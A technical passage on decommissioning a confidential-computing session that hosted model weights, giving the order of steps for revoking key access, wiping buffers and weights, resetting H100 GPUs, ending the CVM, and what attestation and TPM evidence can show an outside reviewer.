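A program has to wipe a buffer before freeing it, because it can't overwrite the memory after it loses access. The owner also has to block new key requests before wiping the old key, or a restarted program could fetch the key again.

| Step | Why it comes here | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new requests, finish current ones, and disable restarts and standbys | Otherwise another copy takes over | Only that the service no longer answers |
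| 2. Cancel the machine's permission and session at the key broker | Nothing can fetch the key again | The broker's settings and log |
| 3. Wipe the data key, temporary private key and token | A loaded model doesn't need them | A signed statement from the approved software |
| 4. Overwrite staging buffers and sleep backups, delete in-memory files and drop the page cache | The software still has access to them | The same signed statement |
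| 5. Overwrite the weights in HBM, then stop every process that holds them | After release, the software can't reach them | The same signed statement |
| 6. Reset the accelerators | This clears session keys and anything the software missed | A new attested session with the same GPUs |
| 7. End the CVM | The CPU discards the memory key | Nothing directly |
| 8. Attest again before loading another model | The old reports describe the previous session | A new report with a fresh nonce |

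If the owner suspects a break-in, step 2 should come first, without waiting for users' requests to finish. After a crash, the software can't perform steps 3 to 5, so clearing the remaining copies depends on the reset and on ending the CVM. An owner should treat those two steps as essential and the earlier wiping as a way to reduce how long the copies are exposed.

The signed statement is only as reliable as the software that makes it. The CVM can create a signing key when it starts and include the public half in its attestation report, so that the signature shows approved code made the statement. The reviewer still has to check the source to confirm that the code wipes what it is supposed to.

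The GPU reset leaves better evidence. An H100 can't open a new session until it has been reset, so the owner can start a fresh CVM that contains no weights, connect it to the same eight GPUs and check their identities and reports. If all eight open new sessions, they have been reset, and the owner only has to trust that NVIDIA's hardware and firmware wiped the memory as described.

No attestation report can prove that a CVM no longer exists. The closest substitute is evidence that the whole server has restarted, because a restart erases a paused CVM's memory key. A physical TPM counts restarts and includes the count in its signed reports, so an owner who recorded the count before shutdown can request a new report afterward and check that it has increased. On an ordinary server, even a proven restart does little to show that no copy of the weights remains, since the administrator could have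 copied them at any time while the model was running.
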